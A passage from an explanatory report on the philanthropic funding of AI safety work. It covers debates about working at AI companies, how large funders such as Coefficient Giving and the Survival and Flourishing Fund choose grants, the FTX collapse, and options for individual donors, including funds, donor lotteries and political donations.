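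The same essay contains much of the case against his decision. Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future. He believes no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them, including Anthropic, try. One commenter thought this read like a full justification for turning the job down, and that Carlsmith could do more good by lobbying for an international treaty.

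*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark alignment research but proposes a stricter test. A responsible company would notice when its safety efforts were failing and stop building larger models until it understood them better. The post argues that every major company fails this test, and that people who join one will probably fail it too. If that is right, a safety team can do excellent work without changing the company's course.

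Carlsmith agrees that the world needs ways to restrain the development of AI, but he doesn't want everybody to work on restraint alone. A pause gives time for research on how to make powerful systems safe, so somebody has to do that research. Companies can also support restraint by sharing evidence of danger and backing sensible laws. But he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing such things at great cost to its business.

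A year later, Anthropic's conduct gave him some reason to be wary. The company had privately circulated a draft federal bill. As Wiblin describes it, only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, any order would expire after 45 days, and states could no longer require companies to publish safety plans. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving a hostile administration more discretion. After an outcry, the company promised to rewrite the bill's limits on state law, but by early November it hadn't offered to let states halt training.

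This counts against the reasoning of people who take ordinary engineering jobs at Anthropic because they think the company as a whole makes their work worthwhile. It doesn't refute Carlsmith's argument for his own job, which depends mostly on whether he improves the document he was hired to write.

### Whether the movement helped start the race

Critics say that effective altruists have sped up the race they fear. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI money and credibility. Christiano, who advised the foundation, helped invent RLHF. Carlsmith cites Amodei's work on early GPT models as one way people now at Anthropic accelerated AI. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, roughly a third of the $1.45 billion that Vox reported the company had raised by July 2023.

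The usual defence is that others would have built the same systems. The timing and funding suggest that the movement didn't start the race to build them. DeepMind was already a leading company in 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and OpenAI had been founded more than a year earlier. The grant was less than 0.3 per cent of the $11 billion OpenAI had raised by mid-2023, most of which came from Microsoft.

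The defence is less convincing about the speed of the race. Google might have released something like ChatGPT eventually, but if people close to the movement brought it forward by a year, everyone working on safety may have lost that year. OpenAI has argued that early releases make the world safer because people can adapt to AI gradually. 80,000 Hours takes the argument seriously but doubts Altman's sincerity, because he has also tried to increase the world's supply of computing power. Anthropic's effect is the hardest to dismiss, since another competitor with experienced staff gives the others more reason to hurry.

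Christiano's career shows how hard it is to separate the harm of working at a frontier AI company from the benefit. After leaving OpenAI, he became head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks they should probably slow down now. People take his warning seriously partly because he helped develop the technology.

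Amodei still relies on a version of the claim that others would build powerful AI anyway. Lifland (2026) quotes him in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* as calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. He would resume, as slowly as possible, only if China were determined to race regardless.

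Anyone who justifies working at Anthropic by saying that a rival would otherwise build the same models first has a strong reason to support such negotiations, because an agreement that rivals kept would remove that justification. The defence also reduces the credit the movement can claim. If others would soon have built the same models, some might also have invented the same safety techniques.

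## How the large funders choose AI grants

A few very rich donors pay for much of the AI safety work outside the AI companies, but they rarely pick the projects themselves. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, employs specialists who find and investigate possible grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of advisers to rate each applicant numerically and uses software to divide the money based on those ratings.

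### From an idea to a payment

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself, so two researchers who want to start a group that tests AI models for deception may not need to apply. Its *Grantmaking Process* explains that a staff member, the grant investigator, talks to them first and then writes a short note for a senior colleague. If the colleague isn't interested, the idea stops there and the researchers have lost very little time.

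If the colleague agrees, the investigator looks more closely, which typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the researchers' time. She asks what they would do with grants of different sizes and what might go wrong. She then argues for the grant in a longer document, and senior staff usually decide within a week or two. An outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, carries out legal checks and pays the grant. More than 99.5 per cent of approved grants go through. In 2024 the median American non-profit waited 22 days for payment after approval, and the median foreign university waited 76.

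The investigator usually checks on progress about every six months. By default the group doesn't have to write formal reports. If it wants more money when the grant ends, somebody investigates again.

The foundation's senior staff don't have to find every grant convincing. Helen Toner, who managed this process before she joined OpenAI's board, describes a "50/40/10" rule from 2017 in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. Senior staff had to agree with the case for at least half of a specialist's grants. Up to 40 per cent could be grants they could imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10 per cent could go to grants that met neither test, after some basic checks. The foundation wanted the person who knew a field best to make most of the decisions in it.

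### Betting on hits

This trust in specialists comes from Karnofsky's (2016) argument in *Hits-based giving* that a few enormous successes probably account for most of the good that donors do. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. It valued equally a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000.

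Karnofsky's examples included Katharine McCormick, who paid for early research on the contraceptive pill when governments and other funders wouldn't fund it. Requiring strong evidence or expert agreement would have excluded her grant. He thought committees had a similar effect, because a decision that satisfies many people will usually be sensible but very rarely extraordinary.

He applied the same argument to conflicts of interest. If he had barred his friends in the movement from advising him or applying for money, he would have lost the views of the people whose judgement he valued most. He knew that relying on them could trap the foundation in a bubble, so he promised to disclose relationships to the people who approved grants and to look for opposing views. But in August 2017 the foundation stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the groups it funded.

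Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now requires investigators to list close friends, partners, relatives and past employers at least once a year. The legal team can require an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. Outsiders usually can't see the lists, so they still have to trust that the process works.

Hits are easy to find in history books, which leave out most of the failures. Karnofsky acknowledged this problem but replied that he had taken his examples from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, wanted a proper count and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out the study. Even with a good record of results, it would take a long time to judge a funder, because one that makes 20 grants, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, still has a 12 per cent chance of seeing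 no successes.

AI adds a difficulty, because it is hard to say what a hit looks like. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) presents MATS as one. The foundation gave $250,000 in 2019 to what was then a side project by people connected with a Stanford student group, and the first cohort had five fellows. The programme now trains around a hundred at a time. That is an impressive return if the aim was to build a training programme, but it doesn't tell the foundation how much safer AI has become. (The chief executive, Alexander Berger, discloses in the letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December.)

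Karnofsky compared his approach to venture capital, where investors expect most companies to fail. But unlike a failed investment, which loses at most the money put in, a grant can make the world worse. If the risky grant above also had a 10 per cent chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected benefit would fall from 500 lives to zero. Critics think the foundation's 2017 grant to OpenAI did make the world worse.

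The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious than the original. It warns that the staff's estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose a safer grant. It also lists disappointments, such as a campaign for pandemic preparedness that failed to win most of the government money it sought.

### Why the same foundation buys malaria nets

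Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, and about a third of it went to AI safety. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains most of why the foundation also spends money on malaria, which someone who thinks AI could kill everybody might question.

He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. His clearest example compares helping people with helping hens. At the time, GiveWell estimated that malaria nets could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life was 25 per cent better for two years, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, at one cent per year.

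If a year of a hen's life is worth as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns are 10,000 times better than nets. If a person's year is worth a hundred times as much as a hen's, the campaigns are still a hundred times better, but if hens don't matter at all, the money spent on them is wasted. More data on nets or cages can't settle how much a hen's year is worth relative to a person's, and the two causes are roughly equal only if the person's year is worth about 10,000 times as much.

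Karnofsky's first reason for dividing the money was practical. He guessed that in a field like AI risk, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. A funder with ten equal budgets and ten worldviews might do 5 units of good with the first budget spent on the best worldview, and 1 unit with the first budget spent on any other. Putting all ten budgets into the best worldview would then do 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while giving each worldview one budget would do 5 + 9 = 14.

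But if the best worldview were a hundred times better than the others, concentrating the money would yield 200 units and spreading it only 109. Karnofsky accepted that his argument works only when the worldviews are reasonably close in value. Longtermists who estimate that $100 spent on AI safety saves a trillion lives don't think they are close, and a funder who believed that estimate would have to stop buying bed nets.

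The second reason is moral. People with different values might agree, before knowing which of them would become rich, that whoever had most of the money would spend some of it on what the others cared about. If the same guess about returns is right, a rich person who kept only a tenth of her budget for her favourite cause would still do half as much good there as if she had spent it all on that cause. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* uses this imagined agreement to explain why Tuna and Moskovitz support several causes.

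Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* names four worldviews, which centre on global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. It now puts more weight on the idea that there may be no common scale for comparing them. The funder divides its resources among them according to how credible each one seems, and concedes that this won't do the most good by any single standard.

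This leaves the size of each share open to argument. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objects that if worldviews bargain for their shares, the result depends on which one bargains best. He suspects a funder would get more of what it wanted by working out how much it values each outcome and maximising the total value.

Fixed shares can also prevent a funder from doing more for one cause without doing less for another. Suppose $1 million saves 200 lives through nets every year, but spares 100 million hens this year and 200 million next year. A foundation that moves $1 million from hens to nets this year and moves it back next year saves as many people and spares 100 million more hens. Coefficient's shares aren't completely fixed, because it sometimes equalises marginal returns between causes. But it can do this across two worldviews only if it has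 some way to compare them.

Diversification helped the foundation adapt. Berger spent most of his time there on global health and policy, and he doubted that AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He half expected progress to slow, but after several years in which it didn't, he came to think continued fast progress was most likely. By then, the foundation already had specialists and grantees in the field.

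### A billion dollars with fewer signatures

Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is expected to commit $1 billion or more in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. If Karnofsky's old rule of thumb held, six times as much money would do only about 1.7 times as much good, but Coefficient says it is finding many more opportunities it wants to fund.

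One public tally puts the 2025 figure at about $400 million, based on 226 published grants from two of the foundation's funds. One of these funds covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI, so the total could include work that the $351 million leaves out. The tally may also miss some grants, because the foundation decides case by case whether to publish each one and sometimes delays publication at the grantee's request, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*. The technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, which suggests that the published list is incomplete.

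A commitment can cover more than one year of spending. In 2026 the foundation's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Most of the grants above $20 million that the foundation has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

The largest AI safety grant, $160 million from Coefficient Giving, went to Resolution, an alignment research non-profit founded in June 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant was slightly more than Coefficient gave to all technical AI safety work in 2025. Resolution lists among its founders Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and several people from the research group Timaeus. They plan to automate much of their research so that it can keep up with the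 AI companies. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million depends on hiring targets and computing needs. That would let Coefficient withhold about a third of the money if growth stalls, though meeting a hiring target doesn't show that the research is good. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it already expects to need more money.

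Coefficient Giving has also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute. Under the older process, an investigation alone took at least a month.

Whether a foundation should give up some scrutiny for speed depends partly on how long the work it funds will be useful. Suppose, as an invented example, that one grant in ten is worthless, and that a second approver would catch half of these but delay every grant by a month. She would save about 5 per cent of the money. If the work is useful only during the next 12 months, the delay would lose about 8 per cent of its value, so the foundation should do without her. If the work is useful for five years, the delay would lose less than 2 per cent,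 so she is worth having. If bad grants did as much harm as good ones do good, catching them would be worth roughly twice as much.

Quick approval is easiest to defend for a modest renewal, because the staff know the group and little can go wrong. It is harder to defend for a new organisation that will hire many of the field's best researchers, or for advocacy that could turn politicians against the cause. Coefficient says it has cut delays, especially for grants clearly above its bar, but the investigator who proposed a grant may also be the one who decides that it clears the bar so easily.

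### The shortage of grantmakers

In March 2026, a former grantmaker roughly estimated that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigated AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. Coefficient told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if it hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

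This claim puzzled some people who had money or time to offer. One critic named five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He couldn't see why a foundation short of staff didn't simply send them the money. A Coefficient manager replied that some groups didn't want to rely on one funder, and that others could do some good with more money but not enough to meet the foundation's standard. The rest were waiting for an investigator to become free, which is the only one of the three reasons that reflects a shortage of grantmakers.

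The better argument for hiring is that staff now do much of their work before there is anything to fund. They look for something the field lacks, such as a specialised auditor of AI companies, then find a founder and help to plan the organisation. Coefficient closed its open call for AI governance proposals partly to make time for this. The change may produce better organisations, but it also removes one way for people the staff have never met to apply for funding.

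Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* partly reopens it. The project, launched in 2026, invites people to found ambitious AI safety organisations and compares what AI lacks to the bodies that certify aircraft or track diseases. The foundation especially hopes to attract people who work at frontier AI companies. It competes with those companies for its own staff, since some of its candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work there.

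### An algorithm for disagreement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019, relies on temporary advisers instead of a large permanent staff. Most of the money it grants comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For each round, the fund recruits advisers, called recommenders, who spend a month or two studying the applications and then divide the money using a method called the S-process.

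Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollars would be to each applicant and how quickly that value would fall as the grant grew. The software gives each recommender an imaginary budget. The recommenders take turns, and at each turn the software spends a small sum from that recommender's budget on whichever applicant she values most, given what everyone has already allocated.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $300,000 and spend it in steps of $100,000. The table shows how they value the first, second, third and fourth $100,000 given to each applicant.

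| Recommender | Research lab | Policy group | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 9, 5, 2, 0 |

Ana gives her first $100,000 to the lab, a step she values at 10, and Ben gives his to the course, a step he values at 9. Ana then gives the lab a second step, worth 8 to her, because a step for the policy group would be worth only 7. A second step for the course would be worth only 5 to Ben, so he gives the policy group its first step, worth 6 to him. Ana gives the lab a third step, worth 6 to her. Ben gives his last step to the course, because a second step there is worth 5 to him and a second step for the policy group only 4.

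The lab gets $300,000, the course $200,000 and the policy group $100,000. A committee that averaged the two sets of scores would have given the policy group $200,000 and the course $100,000, because Ana thinks the course is nearly useless. The S-process lets one enthusiast fund a project the others don't like, much as Karnofsky wanted his specialists to be able to do.

The donors decide how much each recommender's enthusiasm counts. They also state how the value of giving her more money to direct falls as her total grows, and the software divides the budget accordingly. If the donors trusted Ana with $500,000 and Ben with $100,000, the policy group would get $200,000 and the course $100,000. The recommenders discuss and revise their numbers during the round, and the donors can adjust the final grants.

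One weakness of the method is that recommenders can gain by misreporting their scores, though the discussions may help to control this. Ben can see that Ana likes the policy group too. If he pretends to think it worthless, the software spends his second and third steps on the course, and Ana's last step goes to the policy group instead of the lab. The result is then worth 27 instead of 26 by Ben's true scores, but 28 instead of 34 by Ana's. A recommender who always reports honestly may therefore end up paying for projects that somebody else would have funded.

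In 2026 Oliver Habryka of LessWrong announced Lightcone Commons, which uses the same process but plans to run four rounds a year and require less work from applicants. Tallinn, Moskovitz and others provided its first funding.

### The other large funders

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Specialist staff find and investigate grants |
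| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI and has a team for AI resilience |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Makes grants and investments from Switzerland |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Uses the S-process |

The sums for 2026 are rough. Longview's is an estimate made by doubling its giving in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess based on $130 million of announced grants. Some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another. On these figures, Coefficient's share of the total would fall from about 76 per cent to 58 per cent even as its giving more than doubled.

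Some of the new funders offer grantees less independence than others. The OpenAI Foundation's money comes from OpenAI, whose models grantees may want to criticise, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience team. Macroscopic widens the range of work that can get funding, because it also supports work on AI welfare and on cooperation between advanced AI systems.

### The FTX Future Fund

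For most of 2022 the field seemed to have a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been involved in effective altruism since 2014, was earning to give on a huge scale. In February 2022 he and colleagues at FTX announced the Future Fund, which MacAskill helped lead.

The fund tried to solve the shortage of grantmakers through a regranting programme, which gave more than a hundred people budgets to hand out. These regrantors looked for projects among people they knew, and the fund's small staff mainly checked that a proposed grant was legal and unlikely to do harm. By the end of June, regrantors had committed roughly $31 million. The programme got money to unknown researchers quickly, but receiving a grant depended heavily on knowing a regrantor.

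By September the fund had promised $160 million, including about $30 million for AI, according to a New York Times report in The Seattle Times. It gave $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center and $1.5 million to Cornell University. Nearly $6 million went to three projects on large language models. These grants were much smaller than FTX's investment in Anthropic, which made up most of the $530 million or more that FTX spent on AI.

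FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. MacAskill and his colleagues resigned from the fund, citing "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that paid for it. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Some grantees had received only part of their money. Others had received all of it but risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's administrators can sue to recover money the company gave away before it failed. These claims are called clawbacks. A company that takes an investment gives shares in return, which gives it a somewhat stronger defence, but a charity has given nothing that the administrators can sell. A group could therefore owe money it had already spent on salaries.

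The Alignment Research Center said it would return its grant. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's administrators also sought records of $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety. They sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay customers.

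Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply for replacement money, but it paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how much to raise its standard for grants. Groups that had expected two large funders had to compete for money from one. Regranting continued on a smaller scale at Manifund, founded in 2023, where independent regrantors make their decisions in public. Manifund gave about $6 million to AI safety in 2025.

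The collapse made grantees warier of funding promises that depend on one person's company. They may soon have to decide again whether to rely on such promises, since much of the new money they expect would come from people who own shares in Anthropic.

### Depending on one donor

Coefficient has started to attract other donors, who gave over $200 million in 2025, but about four-fifths of the money it directed still came from Good Ventures. If Tuna and Moskovitz lost interest in a subject, Coefficient's staff would have little money for it. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller areas, including the welfare of digital minds, and Coefficient's specialists could no longer use Good Ventures' money there, however good they thought the grants were.

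A group that loses its main funder needs time to find another. When Coefficient Giving's farm animal team decides not to renew a grant, it often funds the group for a final year at the same level, though it doesn't guarantee this. A year's notice would help an AI safety group too, but few other funders could take over a $20 million budget.

Dependence may also affect what people say. The director of a group that gets most of its income from Coefficient has an obvious reason not to criticise the foundation's strategy, its other grantees or a company its staff admire. Even if nobody threatens her, she may worry about how an essay would affect her next grant renewal. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, because someone who decides not to publish leaves no record. Plenty of people do criticise the foundation openly. An anonymous survey of grantees, run by someone they don't depend on, would be better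 evidence than people's impressions.

The new way of making grants could increase this pressure. A founder whom Coefficient recruited for a project its staff designed starts out owing it more than one who came with her own plan. Berger warns his staff against treating grantees like subcontractors. He thinks the older practice of funding anything that meets the standard gives more freedom to people who know their field better than the foundation does.

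Having several funders protects a group only if they can decide independently. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research group. Two of these funders are connected, because Coefficient, under its former name Open Philanthropy, had largely funded the Georgetown centre. Tallinn is a more independent alternative with different priorities. He wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, so a group that campaigns for them can apply to him, although its income may then depend on him instead.

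## Advice to individual donors

Coefficient Giving's staff can spend months investigating a single grant. Someone with $1,000 to give can't sensibly do that, because a week of her time would probably be worth more than the donation. Effective altruists therefore usually advise small donors to let a specialist choose, unless they have knowledge or opportunities that the large funders lack. By late 2026 this advice had become harder to follow, because both funds that Giving What We Can relied on for catastrophic risks were closing.

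### The pledge and the funds

Giving What We Can asks people to decide how much to give before they decide where. Its 10% Pledge is a public promise to donate at least a tenth of one's income to whatever the donor thinks does the most good. The pledge isn't legally binding and doesn't mention AI. By April 2025, Giving What We Can counted 10,773 people who had taken one of its pledges.

A pledger who cares about AI can give to the organisation's Risks and Resilience Fund, which passes the money to grantmakers that its researchers have assessed. From 2023 it gave to the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, or about $690 each. Longview is closing the fund because a public fund needs sustained attention and Longview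 is better at advising major donors. Its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page now refers small donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund.

The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Many went to individuals or to projects that nobody else had funded yet. The managers worked part-time, and the fund's outgoing head explains in *Closing the LTFF* that they think their other work is more valuable. He also found that many of his favourite grants, such as those to individuals or to work close to policy, caused legal trouble or risked the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, and over time he considered fewer of them. The managers will distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons.

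The rest, about $1 million, goes to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor with full-time staff. EA Funds, which runs it, expects most grants to be under $150,000. It argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutional funders don't make grants that small. It also thinks most people will do better giving through a fund than alone, because individuals tend to hear about groups with good publicity, which need their money least, while a fund sees thousands of applications and can vet and pay small grants at little cost. EA Funds makes an exception for well-connected donors who know the field.

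Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* page lists the fund but doesn't recommend it, because its new team has yet to establish its own track record. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can says it approached eight possible grantmakers in 2026, and only one, a nuclear weapons fund, was ready for an evaluation. It planned to finish that evaluation by December and to examine others, including the Transformative AI Fund, in early 2027. Most donations made to the Risks and Resilience Fund since October will be held until the results are in. Someone who gives $1,000 for AI risk this December must therefore accept a delay, trust a fund with almost no record or choose a project herself.

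A donor with $100,000 has more choice and could pay for four $25,000 pilots. Longview encourages anyone giving more than $100,000 to get in touch. It also runs private funds, which can support confidential or riskier work because their reports go only to their donors. Coefficient's funds are open to people who give over $250,000 a year.

### Manifund and the donor lottery

Manifund suits donors who want to see what their money funds. Applicants post their plans and budgets on its website, where other donors can read regrantors' reasons for funding a project and add their own money. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, and it can pay within days. This openness helps newcomers use the judgement of people who know the field, but it also favours applicants who write well and excludes work that has to stay secret.

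Another way to make research worthwhile is for donors to pool their money and draw lots to choose who does the research. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, proposed this donor lottery in *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016), pointing out that 1,000 hours of research is hard to justify for a $1,000 donation. An entrant who contributes $1,000 to a $100,000 pool gets a 1 per cent chance to decide where all the money goes.

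Suppose the donor would need 20 hours to find a group that does 25 per cent more good per dollar than her first choice. The 20 hours are an assumption, but *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season* (Deere and Vollmer, 2020) gives 25 per cent as a plausible gain for someone who finds a better organisation in the same field.

| | Gives $1,000 without research | Enters the lottery |
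|---|---|---|
| Money she expects to direct | $1,000 | 1% × $100,000 = $1,000 |
| Research she expects to do | None | 1% × 20 hours = 12 minutes |
| Value, measured in dollars to her first choice | $1,000 | 1% × $100,000 × 1.25 = $1,250 |

If 100 people with $1,000 each did the research separately, they would spend 2,000 hours to get the same improvement.

A donor who enters a donor lottery doesn't have to trust the other entrants. A wealthy guarantor promises to fill the rest of the pot, so her chance of winning is her donation divided by the size of the pot, however many people enter. According to Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* page, the guarantor also holds any tickets nobody has bought. If she wins, she can still give the money to a fund, so she loses nothing by entering if she cares only about the expected result.

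Jeff Kaufman, a former Google engineer, accepts the mathematics of donor lotteries but doesn't enter them. His *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* (2022) imagines a friend asking where he donated this year. If he has to say that he swapped $10,000 for a 1 per cent chance of directing $1 million and lost, the friend may conclude that he gambled it away, and she still won't know where to give. His more damaging objection is that when he was earning to give, he had enough money to justify a lot of research but didn't do much, and what he did never changed his mind. If most winners are like him, the 25 per cent gain disappears.

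Some winners did use the chance. Adam Gleave, who won $100,000 in 2017, split it between four small research groups, published his reasoning and later joined the Long-Term Future Fund's committee. But interest has faded since the pots reached $2 million in January 2023. Two years later, 21 people put about $108,600 into a $200,000 lottery, according to Giving What We Can, so the guarantor held nearly half the tickets. The organisation then stopped running lotteries, as it announced in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives*. Anyone who wants one now has to organise it and find a guarantor.

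### What a small donor can add

A donor who trusts Coefficient's judgement more than her own can give to one of its grantees and ask the foundation to reduce its own grant by the same amount, which leaves Coefficient with more to spend elsewhere. Coefficient won't change a grant for a $1,000 donation, but much the same thing happens without any agreement if it fills whatever gap remains in a group's budget. Each dollar she gives then does as much good as the last dollar Coefficient spends. She can do more good only by funding something that Coefficient would have left unfunded.

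Small, early projects are the obvious candidates for a donor who knows the people running them. A colleague who has watched a researcher work for two years may know more about him than a grantmaker could learn in 20 hours. Kaufman wishes he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

An individual donor can also make a group less dependent on a single foundation. This has some practical value under American tax law, because a group most easily keeps the favourable status of a public charity if at least a third of its donations come from the general public, government or other public charities. One person's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of the group's total support. A thousand donors who give $500 each therefore help the group reach the threshold far more than one who gives $500,000, unless the group is very large.

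A large foundation also has more to lose from controversy. One grant that angers politicians may hurt dozens of its other grantees, while a private donor risks only her own reputation. Even the much smaller Long-Term Future Fund held back for this reason. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of frontier AI, gets little from the largest funders. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

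When a foundation has declined to fund a project, a donor should try to find out why. If the foundation feared bad publicity or lacked the staff to investigate, the project may be an unusually good use of her money. If its specialists thought the project would do harm, she needs a good reason to believe they were wrong. Other small donors may also be funding it in the mistaken belief that it was overlooked.

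### Advocacy and campaigns

Many donors to such groups believe that advocacy now does more good than research. Michael Dickens, a donor, made this case in a long 2024 review of AI policy organisations. He thought there was an alarming chance that researchers wouldn't solve alignment before superintelligence arrived, in which case only laws that slow development could help, and he chose to donate to PauseAI's American branch. Advocacy also needs donations more than research does, because AI companies pay for some safety research that improves their products but have no commercial reason to pay for a campaign to stop them.

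Advocates still need researchers, because a law can only require safety methods that exist. A clumsy campaign can also make AI safety a partisan issue, which would be hard to undo, whereas a failed research project usually just wastes money. These risks are a reason to check who runs a campaign and which politicians it has persuaded, but they don't justify ruling out advocacy altogether, especially for a donor who expects AGI within a few years.

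Giving to political candidates is the clearest example of something a small donor can do and a foundation can't. American charities, including charitable foundations, may not support candidates. In the 2025–26 cycle, an individual may give up to $3,500 per election directly to a candidate for Congress, regardless of the donor's wealth. Billionaires can also give unlimited sums to a super PAC, which campaigns for or against candidates independently, but candidates control how their own campaign funds are spent and can often buy television time more cheaply.

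Effective altruists have already tried funding a political candidate on a large scale. In 2022 a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a researcher with ties to the movement who had never held office. He lost a Democratic primary in Oregon by about two to one.

The candidates of 2025 had much better credentials. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, championed the RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on the largest AI developers. When Bores announced a run for Congress that October, the alignment researcher Eric Neyman called donating to him one of the best opportunities Neyman had ever come across (*Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, 2025). He urged people to give on the first day and to use a special link, so that the campaign would know how many of its donors cared about AI safety. Two days later, he made a similar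 appeal for Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI safety law, in *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*.

Neyman warned readers of both posts that political donations are public and could affect their careers. This is a serious drawback for people who hope to work in government, since an official from the other party may look up their donations. Gifts to charities usually stay private.

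In *Coming around to political donations*, another donor says he read Neyman's figures, met Bores briefly and was glad that Bores, unlike Flynn, had already won an election. Neyman was also forming a group to rank political donations by how much they would improve the long-term future.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and a super PAC backed by the technology industry named Bores as its first target. Neyman reviewed the campaign in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, two months before the primary on 23 June 2026. The result of a primary is very weak evidence of whether he was right to recommend the donations, because if they raised a candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point, they would change the outcome of about one in a hundred such elections.

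### Why the estimates disagree

Neyman did at least estimate how much each donation would raise Bores's chance of winning. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) went through the calculation because he thinks people should check one another's estimates more often. If $1 million raised Bores's chance by two percentage points, $1,000 would raise it by one in 50,000. To work out how much her donation would reduce the risk from AI, a donor would also have to guess how likely one new member of Congress is to get a law passed, and how much that law would help.

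In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, modelled the cost-effectiveness of programmes for students and professionals in "quality-adjusted research years". The model starts with the number of participants and how many become researchers because of the programme. It then adjusts their years of work for their ability, the relevance of their research and how soon they do it.

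Two reasonable people can put very different numbers into a model like that. Take an invented course that costs $200,000 and has 20 students.

| Input | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Students who become safety researchers because of the course | 10% | 2% |
| Years each works before AI can do the job | 10 | 4 |
| Value of a year's work, compared with a good researcher's | 1 | 0.25 |
| Adjusted research years gained | 20 | 0.4 |
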